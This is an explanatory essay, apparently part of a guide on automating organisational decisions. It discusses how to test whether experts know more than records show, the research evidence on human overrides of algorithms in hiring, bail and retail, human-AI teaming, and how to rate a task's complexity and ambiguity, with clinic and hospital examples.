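A designer needs to sort interview notes before using them to decide what to build. Marx and colleagues offer a way to do this, dividing what an organisation knows into historical, semantic and predictive knowledge, which describe the world, and procedural and normative knowledge, which guide action. The examples below show what a clinic might find if it examined how its staff renew a blood-pressure drug.

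| Kind | Question it answers | Example | How the system could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | What happened? | A hospital stopped the drug last month | Access to discharge letters |
| Semantic | What do the facts mean? | A dispensing record shows that the patient collected the tablets, not that she took them | A written definition |
| Predictive | What will probably happen? | Patients who start skipping doses in winter often stop altogether | Past cases, if they include the outcome |
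| Procedural | How do we do it? | The receptionist phones patients who have no recent blood-pressure reading | Written steps |
| Normative | What may we do, and what must we not do? | Nobody leaves a patient without tablets over a weekend | A decision by whoever is responsible for the clinic |

The forecaster's fog rule is predictive knowledge, and a camera pointed at the building could probably supply it. The weekend rule is harder to capture because staff may follow it without having discussed it, and they may disagree about its exceptions. Somebody with authority has to settle those disagreements before the clinic automates the decision, or the programmer will settle them by accident.

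Marx and colleagues believe that industry concentrates on historical and procedural knowledge and neglects semantic and normative knowledge. Whether or not this is true in general, it is a useful warning, because if an inventory lists no norms, the interviewers probably forgot to ask about them.

Their scheme treats the clarity of the goal as a feature of the task and has no separate place for the purpose of a decision. The dispute over refills in Utah shows why a clinic should still write down the purpose beside the other findings.

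### Test whether the experts know something the records lack

Interviews show what experts believe they use, but not whether it helps. Some of it may be habit or superstition. Comparing the experts' accuracy with an algorithm's won't show whether it helps either. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a made-up example.

Suppose an outcome *Y* depends on a recorded fact *X*, an unrecorded fact *U* and chance:

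*Y* = *X* + *U* + noise

*X* can be anything from −2 to 2, *U* anything from −1 to 1, and the noise has a variance of 1. The algorithm has only *X*, so its best prediction is *X*. The expert sees both *X* and *U* but uses only their signs. She counts each as +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative, adds the two, and makes random errors of her own, also with a variance of 1.

The algorithm's average squared error is 1.33, of which 0.33 comes from missing *U* and 1 from the noise. The expert's is 2.67. Her crude treatment of *X* and *U* adds 0.33 for each, and the noise and her own errors add 1 each. She predicts much worse than the algorithm, but she knows whether *U* is positive or negative, which no algorithm could determine from *X* alone.

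Suppose a second expert treats *X* the same way but ignores *U*. His average squared error is also 2.67, so the two experts are equally accurate, although only the first knows something the algorithm lacks.

#### How the test works

The test's null hypothesis is that, among cases that look the same on record, the expert's prediction gives no further information about the outcome. In symbols, this is *Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*, where *Y* is the outcome, *Ŷ* is her prediction and *X* is the recorded information.

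1. Collect past cases, each with its recorded inputs, the expert's decision and the outcome.
2. Pair cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as similar as possible.
3. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
4. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two decisions, so that each case gets the decision the expert made about the other. Then count the errors again.
5. Repeat the fourth step many times, say 1,000. Work out how often the shuffled decisions produce fewer errors than the real ones, breaking ties at random. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

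If the expert used only the recorded inputs, swapping her decisions between cases with identical inputs should do no harm on average. If swapping usually makes the results worse, she must have been using information that was not recorded to tell those cases apart.

Alur and colleagues tried this test on simulated data from the example with *X* and *U*. At the usual 5% threshold, it detected the expert's extra knowledge in 94% of runs. When they also counted *U* as a recorded input, so that the expert had no extra knowledge, the test wrongly detected some in only 3% of runs.

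#### Physicians and patients with bleeding

The team then applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine inputs: two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex, heart failure, liver disease, fainting and black stools. The researchers counted patients as needing hospital care if they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

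| Who or what decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who could go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians made fewer correct decisions than either rule, mainly because they admitted many patients who turned out not to need hospital care. They were partly being cautious on purpose. The rule with the most correct decisions would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed hospital care, which few physicians would accept. But even the cautious rule, which admitted everyone with a score above 2, had a rate of correct decisions 11 percentage points higher than the physicians' and missed only slightly more of the patients in danger.

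The researchers next formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine inputs. Swapping the two decisions in a pair changes the number of errors only when the physicians admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed hospital. That was true of 44 pairs. In 42 of them the physicians had admitted the right patient, so swapping made their results worse. In the other two it made them better.

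The p-value was below 0.001, about the lowest that 1,000 shuffles can give. If the physicians had been guessing between identical patients, a split at least this favourable would be as likely as 42 or more heads in 44 coin tosses, which is less than one in ten billion. The physicians were less accurate than a simple rule, but they knew something that no algorithm could have extracted from those nine inputs. Replacing them with the score would have improved the average decision but lost that knowledge.

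The decision to admit may itself have produced part of the result. A patient in hospital can have an urgent procedure, which counts as having needed admission, while a similar patient at home may recover without one or go to a different hospital. This would make the physicians look more perceptive than they were. The researchers reduced the problem by tracking patients who returned, and a specialist, rather than the emergency physician, usually decided on the procedure. The bias would have to be large to produce a split of 42 to 2, but the test can't rule it out.

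#### What a positive or negative result leaves open

The test can show that experts have extra knowledge without showing what it is. Alur and colleagues suggest blood thinners as one possibility. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't account for them and the patient's record may not mention them, so a physician may learn about them only by asking the patient. The test would have given the same result if the physicians had relied instead on how pale the patients were.

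An organisation can interview the people now deciding to find out what they know. The pairs of cases that the experts told apart correctly suit the critical decision method very well, because the interviewer can show the physician two apparently identical cases and ask what was different. This works best with recent cases that people still remember.

The test also detects only knowledge that predicts the outcome somebody chose to measure. Suppose a physician admits a frail man because he lives alone and could not call for help. If the man recovers without treatment, the admission counts as an error. Normative knowledge and purposes can therefore look like poor prediction, and only interviews will reveal them.

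The result also depends on which inputs count as recorded. The Glasgow-Blatchford score sorts blood tests into broad bands, so two patients with identical inputs to the score may have different test results in their records. The physicians might have done better because they read the exact numbers. Alur and colleagues checked this by pairing patients on the exact values. Among the 1,000 closest pairs, 36 swaps made the physicians' results worse and six made them better, so exact numbers seem to explain little of the physicians' advantage.

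No two patients matched perfectly in that version. The more serious difficulty is that close matches become rare as the number of inputs grows. With *n* cases and *d* inputs, the guaranteed bound on the gap between paired cases shrinks only in proportion to *n*^(−1/*d*). Halving it takes about twice as many cases with one input, but 512 times as many with nine.

Poor matches cause false alarms, because the expert may be responding to a recorded difference between the two cases. One simulation used 500 cases with three inputs and an expert who had no extra knowledge. When the researchers paired every case, however poor the match, the test wrongly detected extra knowledge every time.

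Small samples cause the opposite error. In another simulation, the recorded inputs were useless for predicting the outcome. With 1,200 cases, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right about 60% of the time. With 200 cases, the expert had to be right more than 75% of the time to have the same chance of being detected. So if a small clinic finds no evidence of extra knowledge, its staff may still have some.

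### What changes when a model can read the notes

If a language model also read the clinical notes, everything in them would count as recorded. Where the notes mention blood thinners, for example, the physicians would no longer have an advantage from knowing about them. The published result doesn't show how much of their overall advantage would remain.

Hardly any patients have identical notes, so nobody could answer this by pairing patients whose notes match. But Alur and colleagues show that the test also works when *X* is a single number, such as an algorithm's prediction. A hospital could use the model to estimate each patient's risk from the full record, pair patients with the same estimate, and swap the physicians' decisions as before. In the original study, pairing patients on the total Glasgow-Blatchford score gave almost the same result as pairing them on all nine inputs.

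A positive result for patients with identical predictions shows only that this particular model missed something, while one for patients with identical inputs shows that no algorithm using those inputs could replace the expert's knowledge. The information the model missed might be absent from the notes, or it might be stated plainly in them. In the second case a better model could pick it up, so the hospital would need to repeat the test whenever it changed models. The hospital could also use the results to help decide which patients a physician should still see.

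The hospital would have to be careful about including notes written after the decision, because they may reveal it, for instance by saying "admit for observation". The model would then be copying the physician's judgement, and the test might find no extra knowledge because the physician had already written it into the model's input.

Even notes written before the decision come from a person who was thinking about it. The physician asks about blood thinners and writes down the answer because it affects whether she sends the patient home. If software takes over the decision and nobody asks, later notes may no longer contain the answer. A model that matched the physicians on old records could then do worse on new ones. Before relying on the notes, the hospital should find out who will write them after the handover and what those people will still have reason to ask.

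## Check whether human judgement improves the decisions

People often use context badly, which is the strongest objection to worrying about its loss. A manager may have liked an applicant in an interview, but that impression improves the hiring decision only if he gives it the right weight. If people give such information too much weight, or weigh it differently from one day to the next, a system that never receives it may decide better. Before an organisation spends money on preserving its staff's judgement, it should check whether that judgement improves its decisions.

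### Formulas, clinicians and the broken leg

Psychologists have argued about whether human judgement improves decisions since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making predictions about a person. They were clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement, and statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts in the same way every time. About 20 studies had compared the two by then. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, Meehl concluded that they strongly favoured the formula.

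In one early comparison, psychiatric staff and a formula both predicted how patients would respond to shock therapy. The formula did much better, even though its inputs were vague impressions like those the staff themselves formed about patients. The staff seem to have been weak at combining what they noticed. Later reviews found more generally that people collect information well but are worse at putting it together.

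In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In more than half of the studies, the formula had no substantial advantage, though it is usually cheaper than an expert.

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data behind it.

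Automated systems do miss facts this obvious, and have set prices that any shop assistant would have rejected. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention software that tracked competitors' prices without supervision and eventually priced a textbook at $23 million. In another case, software priced thousands of products at £0.01, and small sellers lost up to £100,000.

But most reasons people have for overruling a formula are weaker than a broken leg, which anyone can verify and which almost rules out a trip to the cinema. A feeling that an applicant lacks drive is harder to verify and much less conclusive. The practical question is how often people are right when they think they have a reason as strong as a broken leg.

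### Professionals miss context too

Many physicians don't ask about a patient's circumstances, although software that ignores those circumstances compares poorly with the physicians who do. Saul Weiner, a physician, and his colleagues trained actors to pose as patients and sent them to see 111 internists in Chicago and Milwaukee. The actors made 399 visits between 2007 and 2009 (Moyer, 2010), and the internists did not know which patients were actors.

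Each actor hinted at a possible medical complication and at something in the patient's life that might matter to the treatment. In the University of Illinois Chicago's *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*, Weiner gives the example of a patient whose diabetes is out of control because he has lost his insurance and can't afford his medicine. Raising the dose follows the standard protocol but won't help him. Weiner calls this a contextual error.

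The physicians followed up 51% of the hints about the patient's life and 63% of the medical ones. When neither kind of hint led to a real complication, they planned the right care in 73% of visits. This fell to 38% when there was a medical complication, 22% when there was a complication in the patient's life, and 9% when there were both. Physicians usually had to ask about a hint to plan the right care, but some asked, heard the answer and still chose the wrong treatment.

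These figures are not error rates for ordinary practice, because the researchers used only four scenarios and designed every visit to give the physician a chance to go wrong. The actors were also strangers to the physicians, so the experiment could not measure what a physician learns about a patient over ten years. Still, it shows why an organisation should compare a system with what its staff actually do rather than with what a good physician would do on a quiet day. For example, a clinic can use a questionnaire to ask every patient whether he can afford his medicine. Software that includes this question and refers patients to somebody who can help may handle context better than a physician who never asks, even if the physician understands much more about their lives.

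Before the handover, the organisation can measure actual practice by checking a sample of past decisions, or by sending in test cases as Weiner's team did. If it waits until afterwards, people will tend to compare the software's recorded mistakes with their memory of how well the staff did.

### What happens when people overrule a system

A person *overrides* a system when they replace its output with a different decision. Overrides test human judgement directly, because each time the person believed they knew better than the system.

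In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), the economists Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. Introducing the test made new workers stay about 25% longer on average. This mattered to the firms because they paid new workers for several weeks of training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

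The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Among 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with workers staying about 6% less time, even when comparing managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. In the firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that these managers were choosing workers who left sooner but produced more.

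The firms' data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where the green applicants had turned the job down. This explanation is less likely because the result held when the researchers looked only at groups with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy. However, the jobs were simple, and the managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's impressions to be worth more in skilled work.

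#### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that came before 62 judges in a large city on the US east coast. A bail judge decides whether a defendant may go home before trial. By law, these judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence, which the researchers call misconduct. An algorithm estimated this risk from facts such as age and earlier arrests, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases.

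A judge might do this because she wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did, which doesn't mean she judges risk badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

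On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better and worse judges used the recorded risk factors in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. Both groups had similar years of experience, so seniority would not have identified the better judges.

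None of these judges had much context. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. We can therefore learn little from the study about judges who question defendants properly. Much of the extra information, including homelessness and signs of mental illness, was already in the report, so a better algorithm could have used it too.

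#### Merchants and new products

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a randomised experiment at a car parts retailer. The retailer's software recommended removing certain products from its stores, and its merchants could decide to keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchant in the other 85%.

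The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They lowered profits on mature and declining products but raised them on products whose sales were still growing. This is probably because an old product's long sales history already contains most of what a merchant knows about it, whereas a new product has little history to draw on. Something similar may explain why the newer sepsis system that Sivaraman and colleagues tested in 2026 lost much of its estimated advantage over doctors in complicated cases.

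Human judgement does sometimes seem to help. Some research on child-welfare services suggests that caseworkers' overrides improve accuracy and reduce racial disparities. Angelova and colleagues also mention a study that found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

### When people and AI decide together

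Many organisations respond to doubts about an AI system by giving a person the final say. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested whether this helps by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, such as whether to approve a loan or admit a patient. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its level of confidence, made no significant difference.

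The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design and an AI that was equally accurate in each task:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
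|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. People who could hardly tell a fake review from a real one presumably couldn't tell when the AI had misjudged a review either.

AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so it will now outperform people at more tasks, and if this pattern holds, giving people the final say will reduce accuracy more often. However, the people in these two tasks saw the same reviews and pictures as the AI, so they could contribute skill but no extra context. A physician, by contrast, may know something about her patient that the software doesn't have.

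Angelova and colleagues report that Agarwal and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with professional radiologists and found that giving them an AI's predictions did not make correct decisions more likely on average, unless the radiologists also had contextual information. This suggests that an organisation that wants a person to check the software's answer should make sure she can also see the patient's history.

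### When an override adds more than it costs

These findings are consistent if an override can introduce both relevant information that the system lacks and the person's own errors. Overrides improve decisions when the information helps more than the errors hurt.

The made-up example from Alur and colleagues helps show how the two effects compare. The algorithm uses only *X* and has an average squared error of 1.33. The expert knows *X* and also whether the unrecorded fact *U* is positive or negative.

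Suppose she now sees the algorithm's prediction and adjusts it. *U* lies between −1 and 1, so a sensible adjustment is to add 0.5 when *U* is positive and subtract 0.5 when it is negative. But she also makes random errors, with variance *v*, and leans too far in one direction by a constant amount, *b*. The average squared error is then

1.08 + *v* + *b*²

Her knowledge of *U* reduces the error from 1.33 to 1.08, a gain of 0.25, so her adjustments help only if *v* + *b*² is less than 0.25. In the original example her random errors had a variance of 1, so even with no bias her adjustments would raise the error from 1.33 to 2.08.

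A bail judge who reacts to somebody else's crime adds random error, while one who gives weight to race may add bias. The best judges seem to have gained more from what they knew than they lost through error.

The expert could also contribute her information without the errors by reporting only whether *U* is positive or negative and letting the algorithm make the adjustment. According to the formula, the error falls to 1.08 if her reports are right. A hospital could do the same by asking nurses to record whether a patient's legs are swollen and letting the software use the answer. The shock-therapy study worked in much this way, since people supplied the impressions and a formula combined them.

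This works only for facts that somebody has thought to ask about. No hospital form covers every unusual fact that could change a decision, so staff still need a way to overrule the software when something unexpected comes up.

### Compare overridden cases with accepted ones

An organisation that already lets its staff override a system can check whether the overrides improve its decisions. Comparing the outcomes of overridden and accepted cases can be badly misleading, however. In the bail study, defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than low-risk defendants whom judges released in line with it. The algorithm had already rated the first group as riskier, so the gap mostly confirms that its scores predict misconduct. It doesn't show whether the judges chose the right people to release within that group.

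Checking whether an override improved a decision means comparing what happened after it with what would have happened without it. The second is often unknown because of the selection problem, in which a decision can prevent the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. For example, a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, and a firm never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed.

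Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 16 commit misconduct, a rate of 20%. The algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people. Twelve of those 70 committed misconduct. The judge jailed the other ten, so nobody knows whether they would have committed misconduct. If none of them would have, the algorithm's rate would have been 12 out of 80, or 15%. If all of them would have, it would have been 22 out of 80, or 27.5%. The judge might therefore be better or worse than the algorithm.

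The same uncertainty affects real data. Angelova and colleagues found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98% under the best and worst assumptions about every detained defendant.

#### Use other people's decisions to fill the gap

They narrowed this range by using the fact that judges worked in shifts, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant got. Some judges had released people whom others would have detained, and the outcomes of those cases help to show what similar detained defendants might have done if released.

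In the example, take all the defendants whom the algorithm would release. Suppose one judge released 80% of the people in this category who came before her, and 13.5% of those she released committed misconduct. Another released 90%, and the rate was 15.5%. Extending the line to a judge who released all of them gives 17.5%, which is the estimate for the algorithm. The first judge's misconduct rate of 20% is therefore 2.5 points worse. The method depends on cases reaching judges by chance and on the trend continuing up to 100%. It is safest where some people already release, admit or approve nearly everyone in the category.

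Hoffman and colleagues found another partial solution. Some applicants whom managers had passed over joined the same firm in a later month, so the researchers could see how long they stayed. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red ones whom managers had chosen first. They also seemed to stay about 4% longer than the yellow ones, but that estimate was too uncertain to rely on.

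#### Randomise where it is safe

Randomising, as the car-parts retailer did, avoids the problem. When the software and the merchant disagreed, the retailer chose at random whose decision the store would follow, so it could compare the profits. A hospital could do this only where both choices were medically acceptable, and a court could hardly do it at all. But many organisations make decisions where either choice is reasonable and a mistake is easy to correct.

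Whatever the method, staff should record the reason for an override when they make it, before anyone knows the outcome. The organisation can then separate overrides that cite a fact missing from the system's inputs, such as a recent bereavement, from those that express a different opinion about the same facts. If the first group turns out well and the second badly, the organisation can ask staff to name a missing fact before they override, and can add the most common of these facts to the system's inputs.

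A decision can look like a mistake if it serves a purpose that nobody measured, as in the emergency-room test. The bail judges had only one legal purpose, but a caseworker may override a system to keep siblings together.

#### Find out where judgement helps

An average can hide which cases benefit from overrides and which people make good ones. Splitting the cases into smaller groups can quickly leave too few in each. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) returns to the emergency-room patients with bleeding and groups 2,893 of them by the nine inputs to the risk score. Most of the resulting 669 groups contained only a handful of patients.

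They therefore put patients together if the available algorithms could not usefully tell them apart, even when their records differed. Formally, a group *S* qualifies if, for every algorithm *f* that the hospital could realistically use,

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ *α*

where *X* is the recorded information, *Y* is the outcome and *α* is a small number. Within such a group, no algorithm's predictions rise and fall with the outcome by more than a trivial amount. If the physicians' decisions do, they are adding something. With simple decision trees as the available algorithms, more than 5,000 possible combinations of inputs collapsed into seven groups. A hospital can test seven groups, and use the physicians' judgement in those where it improves the predictions.

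It is harder to find out which people are good at overriding. Even with nearly 38,000 cases, Angelova and colleagues generally could not reliably identify which judges beat the algorithm, though they could estimate what share did. A clinic with five physicians and a few dozen overrides a year has far too few to rank the physicians by results. It would learn more by reading the reasons they gave.

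## Rate how complex and how ambiguous the task is

A clinic with too few overrides to rank its physicians can still examine a task before automating it. Complexity and ambiguity both make decisions hard, but they cause different losses. In a complex task, the system tends to fail in unusual circumstances that nobody specified and its data hardly covered. More data can help with those failures, but more data of the same kind doesn't settle the right answer when the task is ambiguous.

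### Complexity makes special cases common

Special circumstances that each seem too rare to design for can together affect many cases. Suppose 20 circumstances, such as a recent hospital stay or a new kidney problem, could each change the right decision about a prescription refill, and each occurs independently in 0.5% of cases. The chance that a case has none of them is 0.995^20, or about 90.5%, so about 9.5% of cases have at least one. With 200 such circumstances, the share of cases with at least one rises to 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

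| | 20 circumstances | 200 circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with at least one | 9.5% | 63% |
| Cases with two or more | 0.4% | 26% |
| Possible pairs | 190 | 19,900 |

Pairs of circumstances matter because the two can call for conflicting decisions. A kidney problem may call for a lower dose and a recent stroke for stricter control of blood pressure, and neither rule settles how to treat a patient who has both.

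Writing more rules helps less than a team might expect. If the team writes good rules for 180 of the 200 circumstances, at least one of the other 20 still turns up in about 9.5% of cases.

Data helps more with single circumstances than with combinations. About 600 past cases give a 95% chance of including at least one example of a particular circumstance, and about 1,650 give the same chance of including at least one example of all 200. But a particular pair occurs in only one case in 40,000, so the organisation would need about 120,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. General knowledge can partly fill this gap. A language model may be able to account for how kidney disease and stroke affect treatment even if no patient in the clinic's records had both.

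Special circumstances are rarely independent, since illness, poverty and bad housing often affect the same people. Fewer cases would therefore contain any special circumstance than if they were independent, but those that did would often contain several, and the system's mistakes would fall repeatedly on the same people. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* warns that automated tools for deciding eligibility and sanctions can mishandle atypical cases because they rely on statistical regularities.

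### More data leaves an ambiguous goal open

A home insurance policy covers damage from a "sudden" leak but not from a gradual one. A joint behind a kitchen wall drips for nine days before the floor gives way. Claims handlers agree on these facts, but some call the leak sudden because the owner could not have known about it, and others call it gradual because water was escaping for nine days.

Suppose the insurer's records show that handlers paid 60% of such claims. Ten times as many records would give a more precise estimate of that percentage, but would not show whether the company ought to pay. Software trained to give the most common answer would pay all of these claims, even though the handlers disagreed and nobody had decided to make that the rule.

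Ambiguous facts are easier to resolve than ambiguous goals, because a different kind of data can settle them. For example, a phone call may establish why a patient has a two-month gap in her dispensing record. When a goal is ambiguous, somebody with authority, such as the insurer's management or a court, has to decide what it means.

Gaps in a complex specification cause scattered mistakes in unusual cases, while a bad reading of "sudden" causes the same mistake in every claim of that type. Consistency has some value, since customers with identical leaks no longer get different answers from different handlers. But the company no longer sees handlers disagree, which was the clearest sign of a problem with the policy's wording.

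### Prediction is worth little without a goal

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) splits a decision into prediction, which estimates what situation the decision-maker is in, and judgement, which works out how good or bad each possible action would be in that situation. For example, when a bank's software flags a card payment as possibly fraudulent, the bank still has to decide how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer compared with letting a thief through.

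Standard decision theory says to choose the action *x* that maximises

∫ *u*(*x*, *θ*) d*F*(*θ* | *s*)

where *θ* is the situation, *s* is the available evidence, *F*(*θ* | *s*) describes how likely each situation is given that evidence, and *u* is the value of taking action *x* in situation *θ*. The theory usually treats *u* as known. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a person has to work it out, which takes time.

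In a small example that follows their assumptions, a physician can send a patient to hospital, which is worth 6 points whatever the illness, or treat him at home, which is worth 10 points if that is the right choice and 0 if it isn't. The patient has one of two equally likely illnesses. For each illness, there is an even chance that home treatment is right, and the physician can find out only by thinking it through.

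| What the physician knows | Best choice | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the illness nor the value of home treatment | Hospital | 6 |
| Which illness he has | Hospital, because home treatment is worth only 5 on average | 6 |
| What home treatment is worth for each illness | Home if it is right for both illnesses, otherwise hospital | 7 |
| Both | Home if it is right for the illness he has, otherwise hospital | 8 |

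Ignoring the effort of thinking, a perfect diagnosis adds nothing here on its own, but it adds a point once the physician knows what home treatment is worth. Buying a more accurate model will also do little for an organisation that has not decided what it wants. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) describes judgement as what people use when nobody can state the objective well enough to code it. Ambiguity in the goal is one reason nobody can.

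#### Why very complex cases might suit software

For tasks with many possible situations, Agrawal and colleagues suggest dividing the situations by how often they occur. People know what to do in the most frequent situations, so a programmer can write down the answers. Software can recognise less frequent situations, but nobody has worked out the answers in advance, so a person decides when they arise. Software cannot identify the rarest situations, so the best choice is a default that works tolerably on average, which software can apply as well as a person can.

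Suppose a good decision is worth 8, the default is worth 6, and a person's decision loses a tenth of its value through delay. If *A*, *B* and *C* are the shares of cases that go to programmed answers, people and the default, the average value is

8*A* + 7.2*B* + 6*C*

With shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, this comes to 7.64. If a more complex task changes the shares to 50%, 20% and 30%, the value falls to 7.24. Better prediction might then move a tenth of all cases from the default to people, which would raise the value to 7.36. In this model, better AI leaves people with more decisions that need their judgement, at least until somebody studies those decisions and programs the answers.

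Agrawal and colleagues reach the partly speculative conclusion that the most complex tasks may be easier to automate than moderately complex ones. If a person would have to fall back on a default anyway, automating the decision loses little.

But a person may be able to distinguish situations that look the same to the software, as the emergency physicians did with patients whose recorded inputs were identical. The argument also depends on a safe default, which some decisions lack. The model leaves judgement to people, which was easier to defend in 2019. A current language model can often make a sensible guess at what people would value in an unfamiliar situation, though somebody still has to decide whether the organisation should act on that guess.

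### Harder tasks are not always worse to delegate

Justin Bullock proposed a simpler rule for public administration in a 2019 article that sorted officials' tasks by complexity and uncertainty. As Université Laval's *L’intelligence artificielle dans l’administration publique* summarises his argument, tasks low in both suit automation best, while tasks high in both should stay with people. His examples of work where software restricts officials' discretion include catching drivers who run red lights and processing student loans. Police officers and firefighters, who face complex and uncertain situations, keep their discretion or gain more.

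Bullock's uncertainty is not the same as ambiguity. Tomorrow's weather is uncertain, but by the evening everyone will agree whether it rained.

The rule is plausible when complexity and uncertainty rise together. Nzobonimpa's *Artificial intelligence, task complexity and uncertainty* (2023) applies it only to tasks that are low in both or high in both, leaving out mixed cases to keep the contrast clear. The mixed cases are a better test of the popular version of the rule, that an organisation should delegate less of a task the harder it is.

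#### A hard problem with an exact goal

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large grids. As Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the conjecture was that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

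Few tasks are harder than proving this conjecture, yet it was unusually safe to delegate. The conjecture is stated exactly, and all the facts that bear on it follow from the definitions, so the AI didn't need unrecorded information from human experts. A computer can also check the result, because Anthropic's proof comes with 73,000 lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

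A little ambiguity remains even here. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, notes that Lean cannot check whether the theorem written in its code is the one mathematicians meant, so a person has to compare the definitions and assumptions. That is far less work than finding the proof, and it focuses people's attention on the one part where intention matters.

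Delegation also achieves only the stated goal. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, some with Lean certificates, people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found one of the papers "impossible to read" without AI help. A checked proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a statement is true, but mathematicians who also want to know why it is true still have to work that out.

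*Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) compares playing chess with driving in traffic. Chess can be extremely complex, and a chess robot cannot rely on a complete plan worked out in advance, but the rules are fixed and well understood, and the result is unambiguous. Traffic rules change and are hard to state formally, and different cars' goals may conflict.

### Two ways to rate a task

Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, propose a detailed rating scheme for AI systems. The group includes several of the engineers who described the semantic gap. It rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions:

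- underspecification, or how far the system works without explicit instructions;
- adaptiveness to uncertainty and change;
- breadth, or how many types of task it performs;
- depth, or how many steps its tasks involve and how complex they are;
- the diversity of its environment;
- how often, how fast and how much that environment changes;
- independence from human intervention;
- independence from human oversight.

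Each level has a written description, and a chart with eight axes displays the results. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the scheme on systems including robotaxis, medical triage and air traffic control.

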